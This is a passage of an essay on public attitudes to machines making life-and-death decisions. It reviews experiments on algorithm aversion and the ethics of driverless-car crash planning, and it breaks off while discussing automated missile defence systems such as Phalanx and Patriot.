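People also tend to demand more accuracy from machines than from humans. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the experiments, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) report that a representative German sample thought human experts get 20 to 30 per cent of their predictions about loan defaults or reoffending wrong, which is probably an underestimate. The same people wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Someone who says she would accept a machine "as good as a human" may therefore be setting a standard that few humans meet. Her objection can then look like one of principle when it still depends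 on error rates.

Keeping a human in charge made people more willing to accept the machine than a good outcome did. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose the machine HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with HealthComp's advice.

Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) found in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* that a human veto did not change whether people preferred a computer or a human to decide. In three surveys, they told some participants that humans could override the computer and told others that they could not. The veto may have made no difference because people distinguish between a doctor who makes each decision and a doctor who could step in but may not. If so, a crew member who can stop a ship's gun would reassure the public less than an officer who approves each shot. Kreps and colleagues'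 scenarios point the other way, since support held up when humans and machines could trade control.

### Weighing costs against benefits

People may also object because of how they expect machines to decide. An algorithm usually picks the option it predicts will do best on a chosen measure, such as travel distance or years of life saved. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, call this maximisation and argue that people object to it in moral matters. It resembles consequentialism, the theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, but many people think some acts are wrong even when they produce the best result.

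Their experiments concerned a health insurance company. In the first, 707 people each considered one of seven decisions, from choosing who gets an advertisement to deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine, and judged how an employee and an algorithm would each make it. Participants expected the algorithm to rely on maximisation more than the employee would, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was about the same for all seven decisions.

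In the second, 706 people said how likely they would be to leave the company if it started using an algorithm for one of these decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.81 for advertising and 3.38 for prescriptions. Across the seven decisions, the average likelihood of leaving rose with the average rating of how much the decision touched people's moral convictions (a correlation of 0.93). The aversion therefore varies between domains, which Dietvorst and Bartels say Bigman and Gray had not shown.

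High stakes alone do not explain this. In two more studies, Dietvorst and Bartels asked people about six allocation decisions, from who receives shop coupons to whom a helicopter rescues from a flood, and told them that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate. People still leaned further towards the human the more moral conviction they felt about the decision. In the larger study, with 405 people, this held after controlling for how important they thought the decision was.

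The most revealing experiment asked 1,605 people about the decision to cover medicines. An employee or an algorithm would make it, with or without training to maximise measurable outcomes. The averages for wanting to leave, among those who passed the comprehension checks, were as follows:

| Decider | No special training | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

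Training to maximise lowered the employee's standing far more than the algorithm's, which cut the gap between them from 0.81 to 0.42. This is presumably because people already assumed that the algorithm would maximise. Roughly half of the aversion to the algorithm therefore seems to be a dislike of the method people expect it to use, which they also dislike in a human. The rest may be an objection to algorithms themselves, or participants may have assumed that a trained employee would still make exceptions.

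This explanation fits the liver score better than it fits many weapons, because predicting who would gain the most survival is the kind of calculation these participants disliked. An autonomous weapon that attacks anything matching a fixed target profile need not make any such calculation. Anyone who objects to machines because they maximise an outcome should therefore object more to the liver score than to such a weapon, and should object just as much to a committee of doctors who follow the score exactly. I draw this conclusion tentatively, because an insurance company's customers have reason to suspect that the outcome it maximises is profit.

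*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found a similar pattern with advice in four studies of 2,604 people. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total wellbeing. People expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice.

When a machine is already in charge, however, people seem to tolerate such reasoning from it. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, in dilemmas where an agent can sacrifice one person to save several, people blame a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing. With a machine, this difference disappears or reverses. The two findings are compatible, because a person can expect a machine to count lives, blame it less when it does, and for that reason prefer that nobody give it the decision.

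### Blame for a missile strike

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked what people expect of a machine that has to decide whether to kill. In their story, the military has found terrorists preparing a suicide bombing. A missile could stop them but might also kill a child nearby. Commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the launch. Each of the 720 participants in the first study read one version and said whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the decider deserved.

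Few people condemned either choice. For the pilot, 15 per cent said launching was wrong and 26 per cent said cancelling was. For the drone and the AI together, more people objected to launching (28 per cent) than to cancelling (20 per cent). Blame followed the same pattern, though the differences were small.

In two further studies Malle and colleagues asked participants what the decider should do before telling them what it did. About 83 per cent wanted the pilot to launch the strike, the same share wanted the AI to, and 80 per cent wanted the drone to. Since people held humans and machines to the same norm, Malle and colleagues looked for another explanation of the difference in blame. They suggest that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command that has approved the strike, and so blame him less for launching and more for cancelling. When the story gave the pilot full authority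 over the decision, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points out of 100 to 8.5, though the statistical evidence for that change was weak.

Malle's participants seem far more relaxed about a lethal machine than Bigman and Gray's, who gave CompNet less than 2 out of 5, but the two teams asked different questions. Malle's team asked whether the drone should fire, which assumes that the drone makes the decision, while Bigman and Gray asked whether the machine should be the one to decide. Someone can think that a drone in that position should launch and also that nobody should have given it the decision.

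Malle and colleagues also excluded anyone whose explanations denied that the machine could be a moral agent, for example by saying that it was merely programmed. In the first study, this removed 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. Most of the people removed gave the machine little or no blame. Someone who objects in principle to machines making these decisions could easily have answered this way, so the finding that people apply the same norms comes from a sample that left out many likely critics.

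Bonnefon and colleagues report that people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but are less outraged by discrimination when a machine is responsible. They say it is unclear how far the finding about crashes applies beyond driving.

### After people have used AI

The participants in Bigman and Gray's, Kramer's and Dietvorst's studies had no experience of capable chatbots. Kramer and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter. They asked people whether computers or humans should decide in 18 scenarios, including the distance a vehicle keeps from the one in front, criminal sentencing and the running of a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Those who had heard more about computers doing a task preferred computers for it in 16 of the scenarios in one survey of 98 people, and in seven in another of 100. Participants'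 scores for empathy, moral identity and appetite for risk did not consistently predict their answers.

Kramer and colleagues tested whether exposure changes minds by asking 177 people for their preferences before and after they read an article about kidney exchanges. On average, people moved about half a point towards computers on what the paper describes as a five-point scale. Even an article that only mentioned that a computer could do the job had an effect.

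In a further study with 154 people, opinions changed with the wording. People who imagined a trusted source telling them that computers already run kidney exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. If the source added that nobody yet had enough data to say whether computers did better, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. Since participants gave both answers in one sitting, some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Still, opinions that shift this easily are unlikely to rest on a firm principle, at least for kidney exchanges.

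Newer studies are mostly about machines that give advice. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes an experiment comparing ChatGPT with a human ethics columnist. Participants preferred the AI's advice 59.6 per cent of the time, and people who at first resisted taking advice from a chatbot became more accepting once they saw how well it reasoned. The columnist, Dr Appiah, attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness, which does not guarantee that its advice was wise. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants already accepted machines as advisers.

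In experiments with real decisions, people who had to make a choice about a charitable donation delegated it more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another human, and delegating made them feel less responsible. This fits an argument, discussed by Bonnefon and colleagues, that machines should make tragic choices because they spare humans the distress and the blame. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about the same effect, because a commander who feels less responsible for a strike may order more strikes. However, decisions about donations are very different from decisions about strikes, and people who hand a decision to a machine don't necessarily think a machine ought to make it.

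For weapons, the nearest recent evidence is the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, in which an autonomous defence system fared better than CompNet did. That system destroyed enemy units and killed no schoolchildren, so the difference may have nothing to do with the years between the two studies. Repeating the Baghdad story with people who use AI every day would help to settle whether attitudes have changed.

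### Seeing the cases side by side

Most of these judgments came from people who saw one decider at a time, but Bigman and Gray found that people can judge differently when they compare two. They asked 201 people to choose between Dr Jones and HealthComp for Jason's operation, showing them both success rates. When each succeeded 75 per cent of the time, only 7 per cent chose HealthComp. When HealthComp succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the doctor 75, 72 per cent chose it. The same 20-point difference had not reliably changed the ratings of people who judged only one decider.

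Psychologists call this the difference between joint and separate evaluation. A figure such as 95 per cent is hard to judge without a lower one to compare it with. However, Bigman and Gray also changed the question, asking people to choose a decider instead of rating how permissible one was. A person might pick the machine for Jason's sake and still think it wrong for a machine to decide such things. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the change came from the comparison itself.

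The choices do help to sort the objections. With equal records, 93 per cent preferred the doctor, which fits an objection in principle but also a mild liking for humans. When the machine was clearly better, 28 per cent still chose the doctor, even though this meant 20 more failures in every hundred operations. The difference suggests that about two thirds of people had a preference for a human that, like a pro tanto reason, could be outweighed by better results. Bigman and Gray did not offer the same choice for drones or cars, so we don't know how many people would keep Colonel Jones if a machine did that much better.

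Testing our judgments for consistency is itself a joint evaluation, because it means judging the drone and the liver score together. People who judged them separately might withdraw one answer after seeing both, but the joint judgment isn't necessarily correct. A comparison draws attention to whatever feature it shows, which was the success rate in the surgery study. If people were instead shown that one machine is meant to kill and the other to cure, their two judgments might move further apart.

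### Films

Science fiction may have shaped people's reactions to machines that decide who lives. To explain why people might dislike such machines, Bigman and Gray mention HAL, the computer that kills an astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They take these stories as a sign that humans fear machines with power over life and death, but they did not test whether the stories cause the fear. The computer in their drone and parole studies has a name similar to Skynet, CompNet.

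The name CompNet may have affected the results. The gaps for CompNet ran from 1.03 to 1.61, while those for the more innocent-sounding HealthComp stayed below 0.8. But CompNet's decisions killed people or kept them in prison, while HealthComp's were meant to cure a child, and that could by itself explain the difference. The program in the driving study also produced a gap as wide as CompNet's widest, though it had no name to remind people of a film villain. Researchers could easily test the effect of the names by swapping them.

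Malle and colleagues took their plot from the film *Eye in the Sky* (2016), in which a drone pilot refuses to fire because a child has entered the blast zone. Their paper does not report whether participants had seen the film. Those who had might have remembered its pilot as a decent man who hesitated, and judged the pilot in the study with him in mind.

The best evidence that fiction could matter is indirect. If a short article about kidney exchanges can move preferences by half a point, a two-hour film about a murderous computer could plausibly do as much. Films would also have more influence where people have few other sources. Few people have come across an autonomous weapon, so most of what they picture when a survey mentions one probably comes from a screen. An experiment could show some participants a film clip before asking about weapons, cars and surgery, and see whether only the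 answers about weapons changed. A fear learned from *The Terminator* could be justified, but it would be poor evidence that autonomous weapons are wrong, because the film would have produced it whether or not they were.

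## What does a driverless car decide when it cannot avoid a crash?

Participants in Bigman and Gray's driving study read that a computer program would make life-and-death decisions, but not what such a decision involves. In a driving system, it is a choice between paths, made with the same kind of calculation that determines how much room to leave a cyclist.

### How the car picks a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a research planner with open code, which they ran on 2,000 traffic scenarios. At each time step the planner does the following:

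1. It generates many paths that the car could take and works out how much risk each path would put on every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path above a maximum acceptable risk comes into play only when nothing better exists.
3. It gives a cost to each path in the best level available.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one step, then starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability is based on a neural network's predictions of where each road user will most likely go and how far they might stray from that path. Harm is the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from American crash records, using speed, mass, angle and point of impact. They deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

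The car scores possible paths on risk, comfort and speed of travel as long as acceptable paths exist. When none exists, it scores them on risk alone. The risk score combines four principles: keep the average risk low, keep people's risks close together, limit the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and give less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger. The designers choose how much weight each principle gets.

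The weights this procedure gives to passengers and outsiders determine who bears the risk, even though no step picks a person to hit. When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more, and larger changes cause worse injuries. Suppose a driverless car of 1,500 kg must hit another vehicle at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. If it hits a small car of 1,000 kg, its own speed changes by 4 metres per second and the small car's by 6. If it hits an SUV of 2,500 kg, its own speed changes by 6.25 metres per second and the SUV's by 3.75. A planner that gives most weight to its own passengers will steer towards the small car, and one that gives most weight to outsiders will steer towards the SUV.

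Geisslinger and colleagues warn that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, because people want to ride in cars that protect them no matter what. If they did, pedestrians and cyclists would bear more of the risk on ordinary journeys as well as in emergencies, since the same weights determine how closely a car overtakes a bicycle.

### Brake or swerve?

Suppose a driverless car cannot be sure of stopping before it reaches a pedestrian, A. If it brakes in its lane, it has a 30 per cent chance of hitting her. If it swerves, it will miss her but has a 5 per cent chance of hitting B, who is standing at the roadside. Either impact has a 50 per cent chance of causing a serious injury, and the passengers are safe in both cases. Multiplying the probabilities gives the expected harm:

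| | Harm to A | Harm to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.025 |

A planner that minimises total harm will swerve, because over a thousand such emergencies braking would seriously injure about 150 people and swerving about 25. But those 25 would be in no danger unless the car turned towards them, so B can fairly ask why he should bear a risk that arose between the car and A.

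The calculation doesn't include his complaint, because it compares what each person would face on each path and ignores who was already in danger. The fairness principles don't help him either. The gap between the two people's risks is 0.15 if the car brakes and 0.025 if it swerves, so a planner designed to make risks more equal will also swerve. The principle about the worst possible injury makes no difference, because it ignores probability and the worst injury is the same on both paths.

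The designers could get the car to brake by discounting A's risk if she ran into the road illegally. If total harm and this discount were the only considerations, the discount would have to be more than five sixths. They could also count a risk to someone who was previously safe more heavily than a risk to someone already in the car's path. The car would then brake if B's risk counted more than six times as much as A's.

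Such a weight turns the rule "do not endanger bystanders" into a reason with a numerical strength that other reasons can outweigh. An absolute rule would make the car brake however small the risk to B. It would also forbid much normal driving, such as moving out to give a cyclist room, which slightly increases the risk to oncoming traffic.

Regulators have tended to favour braking. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that allows a car to take evasive action only if this is at least as safe for its occupants and other road users as braking, does not cause a collision with anyone in its predicted path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Swerving towards B is safer than braking if we add up everyone's risk, but not if we consider B separately. It is also unclear whether a 5 per cent chance of hitting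 him counts as causing a collision.

Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, argues that cars should brake by default in every crash scenario because they cannot yet foresee what a swerve will lead to. In the example, though, braking would do as well as swerving only if the chance of hitting B were six times the estimate. An error that large is believable if the car leaves the road, where the hazards Hölzer lists include rollovers, lost control and hidden obstacles. It is harder to believe if the car moves into a lane that its sensors can detect is empty.

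### Whom people want the car to save

The Moral Machine, an online experiment run by Awad and colleagues, collected 40 million answers to crash dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. Users chose which of two unavoidable crashes should happen. The crashes varied along nine dimensions at once, and the researchers estimated statistically how much each one mattered. Users strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old and people crossing legally over those who were not. They also favoured people of high social status.

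Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the format forced people to discriminate. People asked whether a car should kill the man or the woman could not answer that it should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray put simpler questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them the option of treating both groups equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those with the extra option wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

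Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made the new option attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had foreseen this, so in a second study they reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). But the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, according to Awad and colleagues, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

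Awad and colleagues also asked users directly. After the dilemmas, more than 585,000 users adjusted sliders to show how much each dimension should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common answer for gender, fitness and status was equality, which agrees with Bigman and Gray. For age, equality was not the most common answer, and users still favoured the young. The sliders started from each user's estimated preferences, which may have pulled some answers away from the midpoint. There is therefore good evidence that people want cars to ignore gender and status, but the evidence about age is divided.

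Researchers even disagree about what Bigman and Gray found on saving the greater number. In their 2025 book on crash dilemmas, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, thinks they swapped the two figures. Paulo and Kirchmair's reading fits the article better, since Bigman and Gray describe lawfulness as the only substantial difference between their first two studies, and according to Awad and colleagues, saving more lives was the only question in the first study on which equality was not the most popular answer.

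German rules are similar. Rule 9 of a government ethics commission's 2017 code forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age or gender, when a crash is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Those who create traffic risks may not sacrifice uninvolved people. According to Hölzer, Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also puts human life first and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics.

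Equal treatment does not settle what the car should do about A and B, who differ only in where they are standing. The code supports B more strongly, since he is at the roadside and uninvolved. But it is not clear that putting a 5 per cent risk on him amounts to sacrificing him, and a swerving car could be following general programming that reduces injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues read the code as supporting a balance of risks. The Moral Machine does not help much either. When users could say how much it mattered whether the car stayed on course or swerved, they most often answered that it made no difference, and they were judging crashes in which it was certain who the victims would be.

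### Is this a kind of targeting?

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Lin (2016) argues that some crashes are unavoidable and that the car must then choose the least harmful one, which he calls crash optimisation. He imagines a car that must swerve into one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit that rider. This would put careful riders at greater risk of being hit, and some might stop wearing helmets. For the same reason, a car programmed to protect people in other vehicles would hit a Volvo rather than a less safe car.

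Lin compares this with the way a weapon selects targets. He put it more strongly in 2014. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes him likening such a system to the software that picks targets for military weapons, and warning that it could lead carmakers into legal and moral danger.

Driverless cars resemble autonomous weapons in how they select whom to harm. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as striking whatever fits a general target profile, and the car applies a general rule about types of vehicle to whatever its sensors detect. No human chooses the individual in either case. The designers of both also have time to think. Lin points out that we excuse a startled driver who swerves badly, whereas a programmer makes the same decision months earlier, under no pressure.

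However, the planner treats every collision as a cost. If the helmeted rider gets out of the way, the car has done better than expected, while a drone whose target escapes has failed. The doctrine of double effect draws this distinction, and people who accept cars but reject weapons will probably rely on it. It doesn't remove Lin's worry about fairness, because the rider is worse off for wearing a helmet whether or not anyone wanted to hit her. Designers can remove the unfairness by keeping helmets and safety ratings out of the calculation, but this would lead to more injuries overall. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula ignores helmets but includes mass, so a planner that protects outsiders would still steer for the heavier vehicle.

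### A constraint against doing harm

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard asks whether a driverless car should respect the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Suppose Bob will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one case, he clears the road by pushing a boulder down a slope, where it crushes Victor, who is trapped. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob drives on instead of blocking it with his car. In both cases Victor dies and Bob's life is at stake, yet most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

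Woollard then compares two vehicles taking a dying passenger to hospital. In the first case, a trolley driver finds an innocent person trapped on the track and can either stop and let the passenger die, or carry on and crush the trapped person. In the second, a driverless car on a narrow road faces the same choice about a trapped pedestrian. Woollard holds that both must stop, and that the best explanation is that carrying on would be doing harm.

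This constraint is hard to apply to driverless cars because it normally protects us from people. Lightning that strikes a man does not violate his rights. Some philosophers think driverless cars are more like lightning than people, because they have no beliefs or desires and so cannot act for reasons. The right-reasons argument against autonomous weapons also assumes that machines cannot act for reasons. Woollard answers that we already apply the constraint when people do harm through objects. A driver who freezes while her car skids into a pedestrian has done harm, although she did not move. We could extend this practice by treating some person as doing what the driverless car does, or by treating the car as if it were an agent. Woollard thinks our present concepts may not settle which is right, but rejects the idea that no constraint applies.

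The hospital case does show something that minimising harm leaves out. If the car carried two dying passengers, a planner that counted every death would run over the pedestrian to save them. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would probably stop, but only because its measure of harm covers collisions, not illness. If an engineer added medical emergencies to that measure, the pedestrian would lose this protection. Anyone who thinks the pedestrian is entitled to it should want it built into the planner as a rule.

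The constraint gives B less protection. The car may hit somebody whether it brakes or swerves, and in both cases it would be doing harm. The philosopher Philippa Foot, who devised the trolley problem, held that a driver who must hit either five people or one has a duty not to harm any of them and may choose the lesser harm. On that view the car may swerve towards B. To protect him we would need a further principle against turning a danger on someone who was not facing it.

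Woollard also argues that we may demand more of an empty car than of a person. In an example from the philosopher Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Keeling thinks it too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard replies that a person may refuse some sacrifices because her body is her own, but an empty car has no such claim. If killing the motorcyclist is permissible, which Woollard leaves open, the law could require empty cars to do it as a condition of using the road. If the car had passengers and could save the crowd only by putting itself in the way, their bodies would be at risk and they could object.

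### Programming a machine to do what a person may not

In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) argue that we may sometimes program a machine to do something that a person would not be allowed to do in the same situation. Their main reason is that the programmer acts before anyone knows who will be hurt.

In their central example, three unconscious patients have the same rare disease, which will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares a different patient and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, saving the two and killing the one who would have lived. Once doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing a particular patient who would have survived, and most people think that is wrong. Now suppose the doctors must program a robot before the disease has taken any form. Programming it to give the drug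 reduces each patient's chance of dying from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that the doctors may program the robot this way, although a doctor who waited until the form was known may not give the drug herself.

The same reasoning supports the swerve. Before the car is sold, nobody knows who will be A and who will be B. If everyone is equally likely to be either, each person's expected harm is 0.075 with a car that brakes and 0.0125 with one that swerves. Everyone therefore has a reason to prefer the swerving car, including the person who turns out to be B.

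Traffic, however, spreads risks and benefits less evenly than the hospital ward does. Someone who walks everywhere gains little from cars that swerve onto the pavement to protect other cars. The argument works for her only if she is as likely to be saved by a swerve as to be hit by one, which depends on the weights and on where she lives.

Appealing to everyone's interest can also justify too much. Francis and Karhu discuss a town that fits its ambulances with automatic brakes that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. This improves everyone's chances of survival, but most people still think it is wrong. The case is nearly the same as Woollard's hospital car, with more passengers. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's interest provides some justification, which may not be enough. So their argument gives a reason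 for the swerve, but other reasons can outweigh it. Someone who accepts Woollard's constraint can accept that reason and still insist that the ambulance stop.

Johann Frick would reject the swerve at a different point. He holds that a procedure is permissible only if each stage, including any that a machine carries out, can be justified to each person when it happens. At the moment of the swerve, nobody could justify it to B. Francis and Karhu reply that no human acts at that moment, so only the earlier decisions to program the car and put it on the road need justifying.

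This reply holds only if nobody can intervene. If a remote operator could override the car, she would know that B was in danger and would have to decide whether to let the car continue. Francis and Karhu accept this and limit their claim mainly to machines that nobody can override, though they suggest that the fairness of the program might itself make it permissible for the operator not to intervene. Human supervision, which many critics want for weapons, would therefore weaken this defence of the car.

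The defence also does not extend easily to a drone that attacks a soldier. People who share a road can expect to gain from a rule that will sometimes harm one of them, but an enemy soldier can expect to gain from autonomous weapons only if the weapons make war safer for both sides.

### Are such crashes too rare to matter?

Engineers often reply that a driverless car will almost never have to choose between two people. They say that real cars work with probabilities and should simply brake. Hölzer adds that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or gender and cannot always count the people in a group, so they cannot make many of the choices posed in published dilemmas. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez discuss the views of the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Heather Roff, who would rather study ordinary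 manoeuvres, such as approaching a crossing with poor visibility or turning across oncoming traffic.

A dilemma that any one car is unlikely to meet can be almost certain to arise somewhere in a large fleet. Francis and Karhu suppose that each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of ever meeting a certain kind of dilemma. A company that sells 100,000 such cars should expect about ten cases, and the chance that there will be none is roughly 0.0045 per cent. Lin notes that hard braking may be the dangerous option on a wet road or with a lorry close behind, and a rule to brake every time still determines who bears the risk.

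Himmelreich and Roff have a better point about which decisions are important. Over a year, the distance that a fleet keeps from cyclists may affect more lives than its response to emergencies. But this gives the machine more influence over who lives. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues conclude that how to set the weights is a political question about what a community wants from its traffic, not a moral dilemma for a car.

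How much the rarity of these cases helps someone who rejects autonomous weapons depends on why she rejects them. If she thinks it is wrong for machines to make such decisions, but that enough good can outweigh the wrong, she can accept a few cases a year for the sake of safer roads. If she thinks a machine should never decide whose life to endanger, the number of cases doesn't matter. She could accept only a car that follows a simple rule, such as braking in its lane, and she would then have to explain why a weapon that follows a simple rule is different.

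### Safety and public acceptance

Most defenders of driverless cars appeal to overall safety, not to how the cars behave in dilemmas. The best-known death involved no choice between victims. A self-driving Uber hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Endeavors' *Machine Morality* (2020) records that she was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

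Paulo and Kirchmair think it very difficult to say whether driverless cars reduce harm, because the systems now allowed on roads operate in fairly simple conditions. They cite a study in which driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction played a part in almost 90 per cent of crashes. Software would not necessarily prevent all of these crashes, because it makes mistakes of its own. Hölzer warns against assuming that a car which drives well in one environment will do so in another. This applies to robotaxis, driverless taxis that serve particular cities, so a low crash rate in one city is only weak evidence of how safe they would be in another.

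Even a fall in total deaths could hide a shift in risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. If driverless cars cut the total to 60 but 30 of the dead are pedestrians, the roads are safer overall, but walking is more dangerous. Robotaxi statistics therefore need to cover people inside and outside the vehicles separately, and compare the results with those for human drivers on the same streets.

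Public opinion has changed slowly. In polls by Horowitz and colleagues, Gallup and YouGov, support for driverless cars barely rose between 2018 and 2020, and although Americans thought a little better of AI's driving by 2026, most still refused to let it drive their family unsupervised. None of these polls measured what people knew about crash rates, so they can't show whether acceptance follows the safety record. If a person accepts driverless cars because they are safer, her reason depends on that record. If she also objects to autonomous weapons in principle, the cars' safety record can't justify exempting them from that objection.

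## Why is automated missile defence widely accepted?

Automated missile defence is built for emergencies, and its designers know that a person will often have no time to help, whereas a driving system runs into a crash trade-off by accident. Governments have used automated missile defences for decades with little protest, and the ICRC would restrict them rather than ban them. None of the surveys discussed above covered ships' guns or interceptors, so the acceptance described here is mostly among states, lawyers and campaigners.

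### From detection to firing

An interception has four steps:

1. **Detect.** A radar sweeps the sky and picks out moving objects.
2. **Track.** Repeated radar returns give an object's position, speed and heading, from which software predicts its path.
3. **Classify.** The software compares the track with stored criteria to decide whether the object is a threat and, in some systems, what kind.
4. **Fire.** The system launches an interceptor or opens fire, then checks whether the target is still coming and may shoot again.

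The systems differ most at the third step. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed falls within limits the crew has set, and whether it could hit the ship. It does not check whether the object is friendly. Patriot, an American system that launches missiles from trucks, sorts aircraft from missiles by speed, height and path, and sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Israel's Iron Dome, built to stop short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land.

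The operator decides when to switch on automatic mode, which part of the sky to cover and which kinds of object to engage. After that she watches a screen and can order the system to hold fire. Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which the software recommends a target and a person launches. Accounts differ on how often Iron Dome's crews approve individual launches.

### How long a person has

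A missile flying at 800 metres a second, detected 40 km away, arrives in 40,000 ÷ 800 = 50 seconds. To hit it at least 10 km away, an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second must launch within 27.5 seconds of detection, because the missile reaches the 10 km mark after 37.5 seconds and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. If tracking and classifying the missile take 10 seconds, the operator has 17.5 seconds to decide whether to fire. If ten missiles arrived together, one operator would have less than two seconds for each.

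That is enough time to press a button for a single missile, but hardly enough to find out whether the software has made a mistake. The table uses speeds in round numbers to show how much the time available depends on the incoming weapon. A gun like the Phalanx engages targets within roughly the last 2 km.

| Incoming object | Speed (metres a second) | Time from 40 km | Time from 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
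| Fast missile | 800 | 50 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Slower cruise missile, or a jet with a pilot | 250 | 160 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Propeller drone | 50 | 800 seconds | 40 seconds |

The claim that no human could react in time is true for the gun against a fast missile and for any system facing a large salvo, but not for a single propeller drone, which gives the crew over 13 minutes to react.

### Speed and self-defence

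If people cannot react in time, forbidding the machine to decide means that nobody decides and the missile gets through. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx, an automated defensive gun, was on standby. The gun might have missed even if it had been set to fire automatically.

The shortage of time is a good reason to use an automatic gun, but the gun still makes the decision to kill, which the in-principle critic says a machine should never do. Someone who accepts the gun only because people are too slow has a pro tanto objection to such decisions, which the lives of a ship's crew can outweigh.

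The need for speed is also used to justify automation well beyond missile defence. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine now includes a warning that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if two armies both automate their attacks, each leaves the other less time to respond, and that shortage of time is the reason each gives for automating.

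Perhaps people accept automated missile defence because it is defensive, but that doesn't answer critics of autonomous weapons, who ask who or what may decide to use force. Defence does justify force against an attacker. People who fire a missile at a ship can't complain when the crew destroys the missile, and the crew has no duty to wait. But a gun that shoots anyone who walks towards a border post is also defensive, and most of these critics would condemn it. The autonomous system that came last in Jungherr and colleagues' survey was defensive too.

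### When interceptions go wrong

People also accept automated missile defence because it works in a bounded area and a human can stop it. Both limits are meant to prevent mistakes, and the record of Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a test of how well they do so.

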